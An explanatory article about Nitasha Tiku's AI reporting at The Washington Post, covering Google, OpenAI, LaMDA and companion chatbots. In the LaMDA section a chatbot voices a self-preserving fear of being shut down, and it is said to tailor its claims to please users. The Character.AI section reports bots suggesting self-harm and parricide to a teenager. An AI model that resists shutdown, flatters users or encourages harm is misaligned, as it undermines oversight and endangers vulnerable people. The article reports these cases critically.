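# Nitasha Tiku's reporting on artificial intelligence at The Washington Post

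## Who is Nitasha Tiku, and what does she cover?

Nitasha Tiku is a journalist in the San Francisco Bay Area who joined *The Washington Post* in 2019 and became its tech culture reporter. The beat covers the beliefs, power and conduct of people in the technology industry and those they affect, more than products or share prices. From 2020 on, much of her work was about artificial intelligence: events inside Google and OpenAI, the movement that funds much of the research into AI's dangers, and what happens to people who come to trust or depend on chatbots. The Post laid her off on 4 February 2026. By April she was reporting for it again, apparently on a temporary basis.

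### From Valleywag to the Post

Tiku studied English and comparative literature at Columbia University and earned a master's degree in journalism at New York University, according to *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News. She worked for the business magazine *Inc.*, *The New York Observer* and *New York* magazine's website, then for Valleywag, Gawker Media's gossip blog about Silicon Valley. She later worked for The Verge, BuzzFeed News and *Wired*.

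Longform's *Nitasha Tiku*, a dated list of her longer articles, gives a fair idea of her interests before AI. In October 2013 she wrote for Gawker about OneTaste, a San Francisco company that promised personal and professional success through "orgasmic meditation". For Valleywag she interviewed the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig about billionaires, politics and Uber. At BuzzFeed she profiled the cosmetics start-up Glossier, and in 2017 she tried to make sense of Mark Zuckerberg's tour of America, which looked a lot like an election campaign. Roush adds pieces on intermittent fasting among male tech workers, the undemocratic side of tech philanthropy and a church that was trying to promote religion to software engineers. Most of this work is about what people with money and influence in the tech industry believe and how those beliefs affect everyone else, with very little about how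 technology works.

Tiku's August 2019 *Wired* cover story, *Three Years of Misery Inside Google, the Happiest Company in Tech*, points most directly to her AI work. It describes internal conflict at Google, including sexual harassment, hate speech and employee walkouts, and draws on interviews with dozens of current and former employees (Tiku, 2019). Interviewing that many people lets a reporter check their accounts against each other and gives her many contacts who know how she works. Google was also the setting for a major AI story she published sixteen months later and for her best-known one, in 2022. The *Wired* piece probably prepared the ground for both, though this is an inference from the order of events.

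While at *Wired*, Tiku told the Longform podcast that she had always been nosy, then corrected that to "curious", and said journalism gave her a license to ask any question. She also said that she lacked the "machismo" of the breaking-news reporter and liked trying different roles, though some of her later AI stories were scoops.

### How a culture reporter came to cover AI

For years, AI worked where few people noticed it. In Tech'ed Up's *Is AI Becoming Sentient?*, a 2022 podcast interview with the host Niki Christoff, Tiku gave the examples of blurring the background in Zoom calls, finishing sentences in Gmail and matching Uber drivers with riders. She thought companies were now putting their most advanced systems in front of the public almost as consumer products, with waiting lists and excited early users but no very clear purpose. Once ordinary people could talk to these systems, what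 people believed about them also became news.

Most of these systems were large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and are the basis of today's chatbots. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment slightly more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can write by picking a likely fragment, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. Developers usually train it further to behave like a helpful conversation partner.

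Tiku told Tech'ed Up that the breakthrough came from scale, because bigger models with more text scraped from the internet could do much more. She also said the systems are "designed to talk about experiences that they've never had." A model trained on many human descriptions of fear can write a new one on request, so a convincing description doesn't show whether the model feels fear.

Tiku repeatedly covers two fields of work on AI's risks, whose members often disagree. One is AI ethics, which deals with the harms AI does now, such as bias, deception and misuse of data. Tiku gave an example from her reporting on DALL-E, OpenAI's system for making images from written descriptions. OpenAI had removed gory, violent and overly sexual images from the training data. According to Tiku, the system then generated about half as many images of women, and the company had to rebalance it. She inferred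 that most of the pictures of women in the original data had been violent or sexual. That may well be right, but a filter that wrongly removed harmless pictures of women would have had the same effect.

AI safety is work on preventing AI from causing severe harm, including loss of human control. Part of it, called alignment, is about getting AI systems to act on human values. In the same interview, Tiku said the field was drawing billions of dollars in philanthropy, along with research papers, think tanks and university institutes, all within a "sci-fi-ish scenario" that frustrated many engineers and AI researchers. Many people in AI safety would reject that description, but it suggests that, at least in 2022, she sympathized more with the ethics side.

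Companies use the terms "AI safety" and "AI ethics" more loosely. Tiku described Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer at the center of her best-known story, as safety testing a chatbot system. He was testing whether it would produce bias or hate speech, which is AI ethics under the definitions above.

### The AI stories, 2020 to 2026

In December 2020, Tiku reported on the departure from Google of Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher. On 11 June 2022, the Post published Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, which reported Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA, Google's unreleased system for building chatbots, was sentient, meaning that it had experiences such as feeling pain or fear. Her article on DALL-E came out a few months later.

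In November 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Tiku wrote about effective altruism. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and it is a major funder of AI safety work. In April 2023, she and her Post colleagues Kevin Schaul and Szu Yu Chen analyzed the websites in a large collection of text used to train language models. In July 2023, she wrote about effective altruism's influence at universities such as Stanford.

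In July 2024, Tiku wrote stories with Pranshu Verma and Cat Zakrzewski about OpenAI's safety testing and its treatment of staff. From late 2024 through 2025, she wrote about companion chatbots and people who had come to harm while relying on them. At the start of 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk's AI company had embraced sexual material for its chatbot, Grok, and ignored internal warnings.

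### Laid off, then back

*xAI attracted users with a sexual content strategy in its Grok chatbot* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) summarized the Grok story for an Azerbaijani site on 3 February 2026. The Post laid Tiku off the next day.

She was one of many people affected by job cuts at the Post. Folkenflik (2026), in *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce*, reported for NPR that the newspaper, owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos since 2013, was cutting a third of all its jobs. *Columbia Journalism Review*, in *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026), put the newsroom losses at nearly half the staff, more than the third that the Post first acknowledged.

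The executive editor, Matt Murray, called the cuts a "strategic reset" that the paper needed to compete in the era of artificial intelligence. One staff member complained in CJR's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026) that every publication was losing traffic to AI summaries, but the Post had responded with failed AI products. Others blamed Bezos for stopping the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024, after which more than 250,000 readers canceled their subscriptions. None of these accounts links Tiku's dismissal to anything she had written.

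There is no published total for layoffs on the technology desk, and the Post declined to confirm basic figures about its newsroom to NPR. Roush (2026), in *Tech reporter Menn among the Washington Post layoffs*, reported that Joseph Menn, who covered hacking, surveillance and disinformation, had been laid off. Roush's other notices that week were for the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler, for Heather Kelly, who wrote about technology in everyday life, and for Chris Velazco, a personal technology reporter. He also listed Tatum Hunter, who covered the internet, Danielle Abril, who covered technology at work, and Evelyn Larrubia, the senior editor for business and technology investigations. Counting Tiku and Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon, the layoffs included at least nine people who wrote about the technology industry or edited such work.

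Another technology reporter, Will Oremus, moved to *The Atlantic* in March (Roush, 2026, *The Atlantic hires Oremus to cover tech*). But in August the Post assigned defense technology to Verma, Tiku's co-author on the OpenAI stories, who had spent the past year as New Delhi bureau chief (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post taps Verma to cover defense tech*).

By then some of the people the Post had dismissed had come back. Editors began contacting them within weeks, mostly in March. CJR's *The Post Tries to Regroup* (2026) reported on 22 April that about 350 people had lost their jobs. Fifteen newsroom members of the staff union had since been offered a "delayed layoff", which would return them to work through July. At least three others had returned full time. An editor at the paper thought the newsroom had more gaps than its managers had expected because so many people had quit after the cuts.

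CJR listed Tiku among the reporters the Post had asked back. The Post had announced no names, so CJR inferred them from what the paper was publishing. Tiku was probably on a delayed layoff, though nobody has confirmed her terms. A union official said returning staff had heard they would move into a suitable job if one opened over the summer, but a Post spokesperson said the company had promised nothing. Those without a permanent offer were to start receiving severance pay in September. There is no public record that the Post has permanently rehired Tiku, or of what position, if any, she has held there since July.

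### What each kind of evidence can show

AI companies keep most of their work private, so a reporter covering them depends heavily on current and former employees for information. Some agree to be named, which lets readers look into their jobs, records and motives and lets the company answer specific claims. Lemoine took the risk of being named. Tiku told Tech'ed Up that his openness was valuable regardless of his conclusion, because outsiders had seen little of LaMDA beyond stage demonstrations, such as one in which it spoke as a paper airplane. Lemoine could report what LaMDA wrote, but he was no better able than anyone else to know whether it felt anything. In Crooked Media's *Has Google Created a Soul?* (2022), an interview two weeks after the story, Tiku argued that the danger was AI real enough to fool people, and Lemoine's testimony is good evidence of that danger.

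Most insiders stay unnamed, usually to protect their jobs. They can reveal things no company would publish, but readers have to trust the reporter and her editors about who the sources are and what they were in a position to know. More sources help only if they are independent, since ten people who heard the same rumor amount to one source. Former employees may also have grievances, and their inside knowledge ends on the day they left. The coverage of the Post's own layoffs has the same weakness, since most of the dozen current and former staff members Folkenflik spoke to would not give their names.

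In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. They were acting as whistleblowers, insiders who report suspected wrongdoing to regulators, lawmakers or the public. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. Without details, outsiders can't easily tell whether such concerns involve a serious danger or an office dispute.

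Internal documents don't depend on anyone's memory. The Grok story opens with a waiver that xAI sent in spring 2025 to its human data team, the employees who shaped the chatbot's answers, asking them to agree to work with sexual and other offensive content. The waiver is strong evidence that the company expected its staff to handle such material but weak evidence of why, since a company that only wanted to teach a chatbot to refuse sexual requests might also have to warn its staff. To support the claim that xAI wanted more users, the reporters needed other documents and people who had been there. Knobloch, in *Media report*, counted half a dozen former employees among their sources, but his headline said only that the images were "possibly calculated". Leaked documents are also limited because whoever leaks them chooses what to leave out.

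Lawsuits can bring out material that a reporter might never get otherwise, such as a dead person's full conversations with a chatbot. But a complaint is one side's case. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which passages to quote, and if the parties settle, no court rules on what those passages prove.

An advantage of data analysis is that others can repeat it if the data are public. The 2023 study of training text could show which websites a model might have learned from, and in what proportions, but not what a given model took from any one site. Companies often keep their leading models' training data secret, so a reporter may have to analyze an older or different collection.

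Finally, a reporter can try the product, as Tiku did when she talked with LaMDA herself. One conversation can prove that a system is able to give a certain answer, but not how often it does, because chatbots choose among likely continuations partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. The tester's wording also matters. Tiku called language models "people pleasers" because they try to supply whatever they are asked for, so testers can easily get the answer they came for. Her readers could not repeat the test because Google had not released LaMDA.

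## What did employees and documents reveal about Google and OpenAI?

### Timnit Gebru and the language-model paper

In 2020 Google promoted Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI group, after a strong annual appraisal. The only suggestion in the review by Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, was that her team help make a promising new language tool "consistent with our AI Principles." Gebru told him that the team was already writing a paper about the ethical risks of such models. Dean asked to see a draft on 20 October, and six weeks later Gebru had lost her job.

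For *Google hired Timnit Gebru to be an outspoken critic of unethical AI* (December 2020), Tiku took this exchange from documents the Post had seen. She also interviewed Gebru and current Google employees, and concluded that Google was resisting the scrutiny it claimed to welcome.

The paper, published in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned that ever-larger language models used a lot of energy and picked up prejudice from more text than anyone could check, and that people would mistake fluent writing for understanding. Before Gebru left, her superiors had told her and the other Google authors to retract the paper or take their names off it. Dean wrote in a memo to staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored research on recent improvements. Gebru said Google had also accused her of not following its approval procedure for publications, according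 to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020).

Employees in Google's research department told Tiku that papers praising large language models got an easier review than papers about the models' faults. If so, the approval process was protecting a product. Only Google has the review records that could confirm the employees' claim.

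Google said it had never fired Gebru. Wired (2021) reconstructed her last days at the company. She was on a road trip when a manager, Megan Kacholia, asked her to confirm that the paper would be withdrawn or lose its Google affiliations. Gebru sent two emails the next day. In one, she set conditions for staying, including an explanation of who had demanded the retraction, and said that if they weren't met she would agree on a date to leave. Dean called this a resignation, and Google accepted it at once. In the other, she told a group for women and allies in AI at Google that pushing for diversity was no use until the leadership took responsibility. Google called that email inappropriate for a manager.

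Gebru offered to negotiate a later departure, which is not obviously an immediate resignation, so "fired" seems the better word. Google's reason is harder to establish. Tiku's headline gave Gebru's criticism of AI as the reason, while the Los Angeles Times' headline gave her challenge on diversity. Both disputes reached a crisis in the same week, and the documents don't show which one led to the firing.

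Nearly 3,000 Google employees and more than 4,000 people outside the company signed a petition calling Timnit Gebru's dismissal retaliation. Nine Democratic lawmakers asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to affirm the company's commitment to research freedom. Google declined to comment to Tiku, except to say that 200 employees besides Gebru's team worked on responsible AI.

### Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

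On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman. Its only public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and within five days Altman was back with a mostly new board. Some of the directors who fired him had ties to effective altruism, and much of the early coverage treated the firing as a fight between safety and business. In their first long account, De Vynck, Tiku and Verma described employees who saw the company's commercial expansion as a betrayal of its mission.

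Tiku's next two stories were more about Altman's conduct. The first, written with Elizabeth Dwoskin, appeared on 22 November and survives in a Gulf News reprint, *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*. A person familiar with the board's proceedings told them that the directors had fired Altman because he was trying to avoid any check on his power. The reporters had also found what looked like a precedent at Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, which Altman ran until 2019. That year its founder, Paul Graham, flew from Britain to San Francisco to give Altman "the boot", according to three people familiar with the incident. Sources said Altman was often absent and put his own priorities first, above all OpenAI. The story also called the episode a "firing", and the Post also used the milder "asked to leave". Graham did not respond to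 a request for comment.

Graham denied it in a May 2024 statement, which Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reprints in full. According to Graham, Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive. Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and a co-founder of Y Combinator, told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator, and he agreed. Graham wrote that they would have been equally happy for Altman to hand over OpenAI instead: "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other."

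In both versions, OpenAI was taking up Altman's time and the founders forced a decision. The accounts differ over whether Altman could really have stayed and whether the founders had lost confidence in him.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to Altman's departure from Y Combinator in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. According to Daring Fireball, they drew on several Y Combinator founders and partners, as well as material from the time, to conclude that the parting was not entirely mutual. They also quoted Graham as telling colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham again denied removing Altman, but he remembered telling a partner that Altman had described all the partners as happy and so was "either out of touch or lying to us." This confirms some of the discontent in the Post's story but not a firing, and "pressed to choose" is probably the safest description of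 what happened.

On 8 December 2023 the Post published Tiku's *OpenAI leaders warned of abusive behavior before Sam Altman's ouster*. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster* quotes it at length. A few senior leaders had gone to the board that fall, alleging that Altman was psychologically abusive and set employees against one another. One employee said that Altman had turned hostile after receiving criticism. Several directors already believed that he had lied to them while trying to remove a fellow director, Helen Toner, who had published a paper critical of OpenAI. Tiku's two unnamed sources called the complaints a major factor in Altman's firing.

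Both sources were familiar with the board's thinking, so they could reliably describe what the directors had heard and believed, but not necessarily how Altman treated his staff. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" and given the board evidence, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. Fortune (2024) reported that she also rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board, and blamed Altman's repeated dishonesty. Toner made the central claim on the record, but she may have been one of Tiku's sources, or close to them, so her account shouldn't be counted as fully independent confirmation.

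Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return, which is some evidence against this account. Tiku found posts in which people identified as OpenAI employees described intense pressure to sign. The posts are suggestive but can't show how common the pressure was. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, later reviewed the firing for the new board. According to a summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to fire Altman, later testified in a deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The complaints of that fall therefore probably strengthened a case that some directors were already making.

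### One week to test GPT-4o

Tiku wrote two stories with Verma and Zakrzewski in July 2024. The first, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, ran on 12 July, and the Sun Journal reprinted it.

OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to test new models rigorously, and then set up a "preparedness" team to look for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Testers check, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. If the risks seem high enough, the company is supposed to bring in specialists such as biologists and outside auditors. A scorecard then goes to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which tells the company's leaders whether anything needs to change.

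GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, was OpenAI's first major chance to use its safety-testing procedure. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. Testers completed them in one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One source said, "We basically failed at the process."

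OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, speaking for the company anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed", though he thought a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Still, he said, the company was rethinking how it did the testing.

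Both sides agreed on the one-week schedule but not on whether it was adequate. The party invitation suggests that the leaders expected GPT-4o to pass, but it doesn't show that they would have ignored a failure, because there was a fallback. Employees also expected the model to pass, and none of the reporters' sources called it dangerous. They worried that a company that hurries tests when it feels sure of the result may get into the habit and hurry them when it shouldn't. Two former employees had made similar complaints under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates.

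In a letter to Altman on 1 August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, cited the article but left out some of its detail. He wrote that multiple employees had admitted that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Both words came from an OpenAI representative, but the representative had said, "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]."

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

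The second story, *OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say*, appeared on 13 July. The Washington Post (2024) had obtained from Grassley's office a seven-page letter to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The letter referred to a formal complaint that whistleblowers had filed in June. *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says the letter was written on behalf of "one or more" anonymous people, so the number of complainants is uncertain.

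Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower payments. They said the agreements also banned disparaging the company, with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said OpenAI had threatened employees with severe sanctions if they disclosed confidential information, but had not told them they had a right to report to the government.

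Such terms could deter an employee from reporting even if OpenAI never enforced them. An employee who has to ask for consent must first tell her employer that she wants to go to the authorities, and so loses the anonymity that might have protected her. The SEC can pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, partly to make up for a damaged career. An employee who has waived that money takes the same risk without that compensation. A court might well refuse to uphold the agreement, but she can't be sure of that in advance, and finding out may mean paying a lawyer to fight a rich company, an expense she can avoid by staying silent. Because agreements can deter reports in these ways, an SEC rule forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

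Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His dispute was about public criticism rather than the reports to regulators at issue in the SEC complaint, but both kinds of clause make speaking up expensive.

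OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post that company policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement did not address the alleged consent requirement or the waiver of payments. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the reporters could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

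Senators responded to both July stories. Whistleblower Network News reported that five senators, led by Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, sent a letter that cited the rushed tests and asked about employee agreements. Grassley asked for the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations, and the number of employees who had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to talk to federal authorities. A low number might have meant only that the consent rule discouraged people from asking. On the day of Grassley's letter, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with a provision that allowed it to cancel vested equity. He said the company had never used that provision.

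In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office justified the bill by citing the chilling effect of AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements. The bill would protect employees who report security vulnerabilities or violations of the law to the government or to their managers. It would also cover warnings about a substantial and specific danger to the public, which matters because much of what worries AI employees breaks no law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

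Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in June 2025, according to Grassley's office, but it was still in committee a year later. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to broaden the current proposals. They described an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired that January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Even under a good law, she would still have to prove why the company fired her, which is difficult.

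### Scarlett Johansson and the records OpenAI supplied

Tiku's story about Scarlett Johansson depended on records that OpenAI chose to share. In May 2024 the actress said that Altman had asked to license her voice for ChatGPT, that she had refused, and that the company had copied it anyway for a voice called Sky. Johansson had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, and Altman had posted the single word "her" about a demonstration of the new product. Altman told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had cast Sky's actor before approaching Johansson and had never intended the voice to resemble hers. OpenAI stopped using the voice.

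The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) came out two days after Johansson's accusation. OpenAI had given Tiku documents, including a casting flier from May 2023 that asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging voices. The flier did not ask for anyone who sounded like Johansson. That June, OpenAI hired the actress who voiced Sky, and Altman first contacted Johansson in September. Tiku listened to short recordings of the actress's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky's. The actress's agent, who would not be named, said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, said that Murati alone had made the final decisions and that Altman was not closely involved.

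If the dates and recordings are genuine, they refute the simplest accusation, that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice from her films. They don't show why the company chose this actress over the others who auditioned. Someone who wanted a voice like the one in *Her* could have picked a similar one without recording the reason or telling the actress. OpenAI also decided which files to hand over. The actress's agent, who was outside the company, gave some support to its account, but her client had worked for OpenAI and had an interest in showing that the voice was her own.

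Hiring someone else did not settle the legal question. Mitch Glazier, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America, compared the case to one the singer Bette Midler won after Ford used an impersonator in its advertisements. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought a jury would have to decide whether people could identify the voice as Johansson's. He wanted OpenAI to explain why Altman had contacted her again two days before the launch if the resemblance was accidental.

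The technology writer M.G. Siegler accepted in *'Sky' Speaks!* that Tiku had "gotten the goods", but added that the documents made OpenAI's case only "for now". Android Authority (2024) wrote that the material showed OpenAI "did not intentionally copy" the voice, but a flier and a hiring date can't prove that. Tiku's own headline also overstates the evidence, though less so. "Didn't copy" is right if it means that OpenAI didn't clone a recording, but whether the company had looked for an imitation remained open.

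### Records that anyone can check

Two stories about Google relied mainly on public material. For *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart* (April 2023), Schaul, Chen and Tiku analyzed C4, a collection of text from about 15 million websites that Google had used to train language models. They worked with researchers at the Allen Institute for AI to rank about 10 million of the sites by how much text each had contributed. Google's patent database came first and Wikipedia second. A notorious source of pirated books ranked 190th, and the copyright symbol appeared more than 200 million times in the collection. The analysis showed that C4 contained a lot of work whose owners had probably never agreed to its use. Despite the headline, it did not cover ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI keeps secret.

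In February 2025 Tiku and Gerrit De Vynck reported that Google had dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. The company had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Its AI principles had listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. The list appeared in an archived copy of the principles but not in the new version, in which Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The change removed a rule that employees could cite when objecting to such work, though it did not prove that Google was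 building weapons.

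## What has she reported about people who trust or depend on chatbots?

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine began testing LaMDA in the fall of 2021. When he talked to it about religion, its responses brought up its own rights and personhood, and he decided to press further. In April 2022 he shared a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" with top Google executives. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical activities at Google. On 6 June 2022, five days before Tiku's story came out, the company put him on paid leave for violating its confidentiality policy.

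Lemoine's evidence was his conversations with LaMDA. In one, he asked what it was afraid of, and it described "a very deep fear of being turned off", which would be "exactly like death". In another, he complained that Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, under which robots protect themselves only if that doesn't conflict with human orders or safety, seemed to describe slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler is a slave. Lemoine replied that butlers get paid, and LaMDA answered that it didn't need money because it was an AI. He took this for self-awareness. But people have been writing about robot slaves and machines that don't want to be switched off for about a century, and LaMDA was trained on trillions of words from the internet.

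Some of Lemoine's questions were also leading. In one that Vice reprinted, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA replied, "Absolutely." When Lemoine published the interview, he acknowledged that he had combined several sessions and edited some of his questions, though not LaMDA's answers.

Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, told Tiku that the company's reviewers had found no evidence of sentience and "lots of evidence against it". He didn't specify that evidence, but he said that these systems imitate the exchanges in millions of sentences and can riff on any fantastical topic. That is a good reason to discount the transcripts, but it doesn't rule out sentience. Agüera y Arcas, who had rejected Lemoine's claim, had just argued in *The Economist* that neural networks were moving toward consciousness.

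Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI group with Timnit Gebru until the company pushed them both out, used to introduce Lemoine to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". When she read a shortened version of his document, she saw a computer program, and she worried about how such a good illusion would affect people. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that people "haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind" behind machine-written words. She objected even to the term "learning", because children learn their first language by connecting with their caregivers, while a language model only predicts missing words.

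Tiku also tried LaMDA at Lemoine's invitation. At first it gave mechanical replies like Siri's. When she asked if it ever thought of itself as a person, it said it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her afterward that LaMDA had been saying what she wanted to hear. He said it thought she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. He advised her on how to structure her side of the conversation, and the second attempt was fluent but still not very impressive. When she asked for bold ideas about climate change, LaMDA suggested public transportation, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags.

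Lemoine's explanation applies equally to his own conversation with LaMDA. If LaMDA denied being a person because Tiku seemed to want a robot, it may have claimed to be one because he seemed to want a person. A system with no experiences could adapt to its user in this way, and so could a sentient one trained to suit its words to its listener. Since both possibilities predict roughly the same two conversations, neither LaMDA's denial to Tiku nor its claim to Lemoine shows whether it is sentient. The test does discredit Lemoine's method, though, which he summed up as "I know a person when I talk to it."

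### The reception

*A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) reported two days after the story that AI researchers mostly thought Lemoine was wrong. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who compared language models to Scrabble players who score points with words from a language they don't know. This is an argument about understanding rather than feeling, since a newborn baby can feel pain without understanding any words. But the only reason to think that LaMDA felt anything was what it wrote, which meant very little if Marcus was right.

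Others objected to discussing the question at all. Vice complained that Silicon Valley was fixated on sentience despite good evidence that algorithms perpetuate bias and discrimination. Gebru and Mitchell made a related argument in the Post on 17 June, recalling their earlier warning to Google about fluent text and blaming companies that hype their systems as steps toward superior intelligence. They urged journalists to hold those companies to account instead of being dazzled.

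It's hard to know how much coverage of bias the sentience debate displaced. Tiku's article did include Mitchell's call for more openness about training data, and mistaken beliefs about chatbots were also a present harm, or soon would be. The broader charge that the story spread Lemoine's claim is half right. The headline attributes the belief to him, Google's dismissal comes in the sixth paragraph, and Tiku wrote in her own voice that the models rely on pattern recognition, "not wit, candor or intent". Anyone who read the whole article would have learned that most experts disagreed with him. But the article tells his story sympathetically, opening with him at his laptop and closing with his farewell message, in which he asked colleagues to take care of LaMDA and no one responded. The story also reached people who never read the details. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's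 AI as 'sentient'* (2022) opened by asking whether artificial intelligence can come alive and described a debate "raging in Silicon Valley", though there wasn't much debate among researchers.

Lemoine wrote on the day the article appeared that it was good but focused on the wrong person, and that Tiku should have focused on LaMDA, which she had also interviewed.

Tiku's treatment of Lemoine's religion is more doubtful. She wrote that he "may have been predestined to believe in LaMDA", and described his conservative Christian childhood in Louisiana, his ordination as a mystic Christian priest and his study of the occult. Religion was relevant, since Lemoine told her that he reached his conclusion as a priest, not a scientist, and later wrote on Twitter that his opinions about LaMDA's sentience rested on his religious beliefs. But "predestined" makes his upbringing sound like the cause, and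 many people without that upbringing have had similar feelings about chatbots. Agüera y Arcas, for example, "felt the ground shift" when he talked to LaMDA.

Google fired Lemoine in July 2022. AI companies no longer all dismiss as absurd the question of whether AI can be sentient. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models leaves open whether they have moral status. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has argued that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious.

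### Character.AI and the families' lawsuits

Tiku's LaMDA story mentioned a January 2022 paper in which Google warned that people might share personal thoughts with humanlike chatbots even when they knew the chatbots weren't human. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had already left to found Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. By September 2024, its average user was spending 93 minutes a day on the app, 18 minutes more than the average TikTok user spent on TikTok.

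The Washington Post's *An AI companion suggested he kill his parents* (2024) covers a lawsuit that two Texas mothers had just filed. One of them, whom the Post identified as A.F., had a 17-year-old autistic son. Over six months he lost 20 pounds, withdrew from his family and began to harm himself. She searched his phone while he slept and found screenshots of his chats with bots. One bot had brought up self-harm as a way of coping with sadness, and another had suggested that killing his parents could be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The other mother alleged that the app had exposed her 11-year-old daughter to sexualized content for two years.

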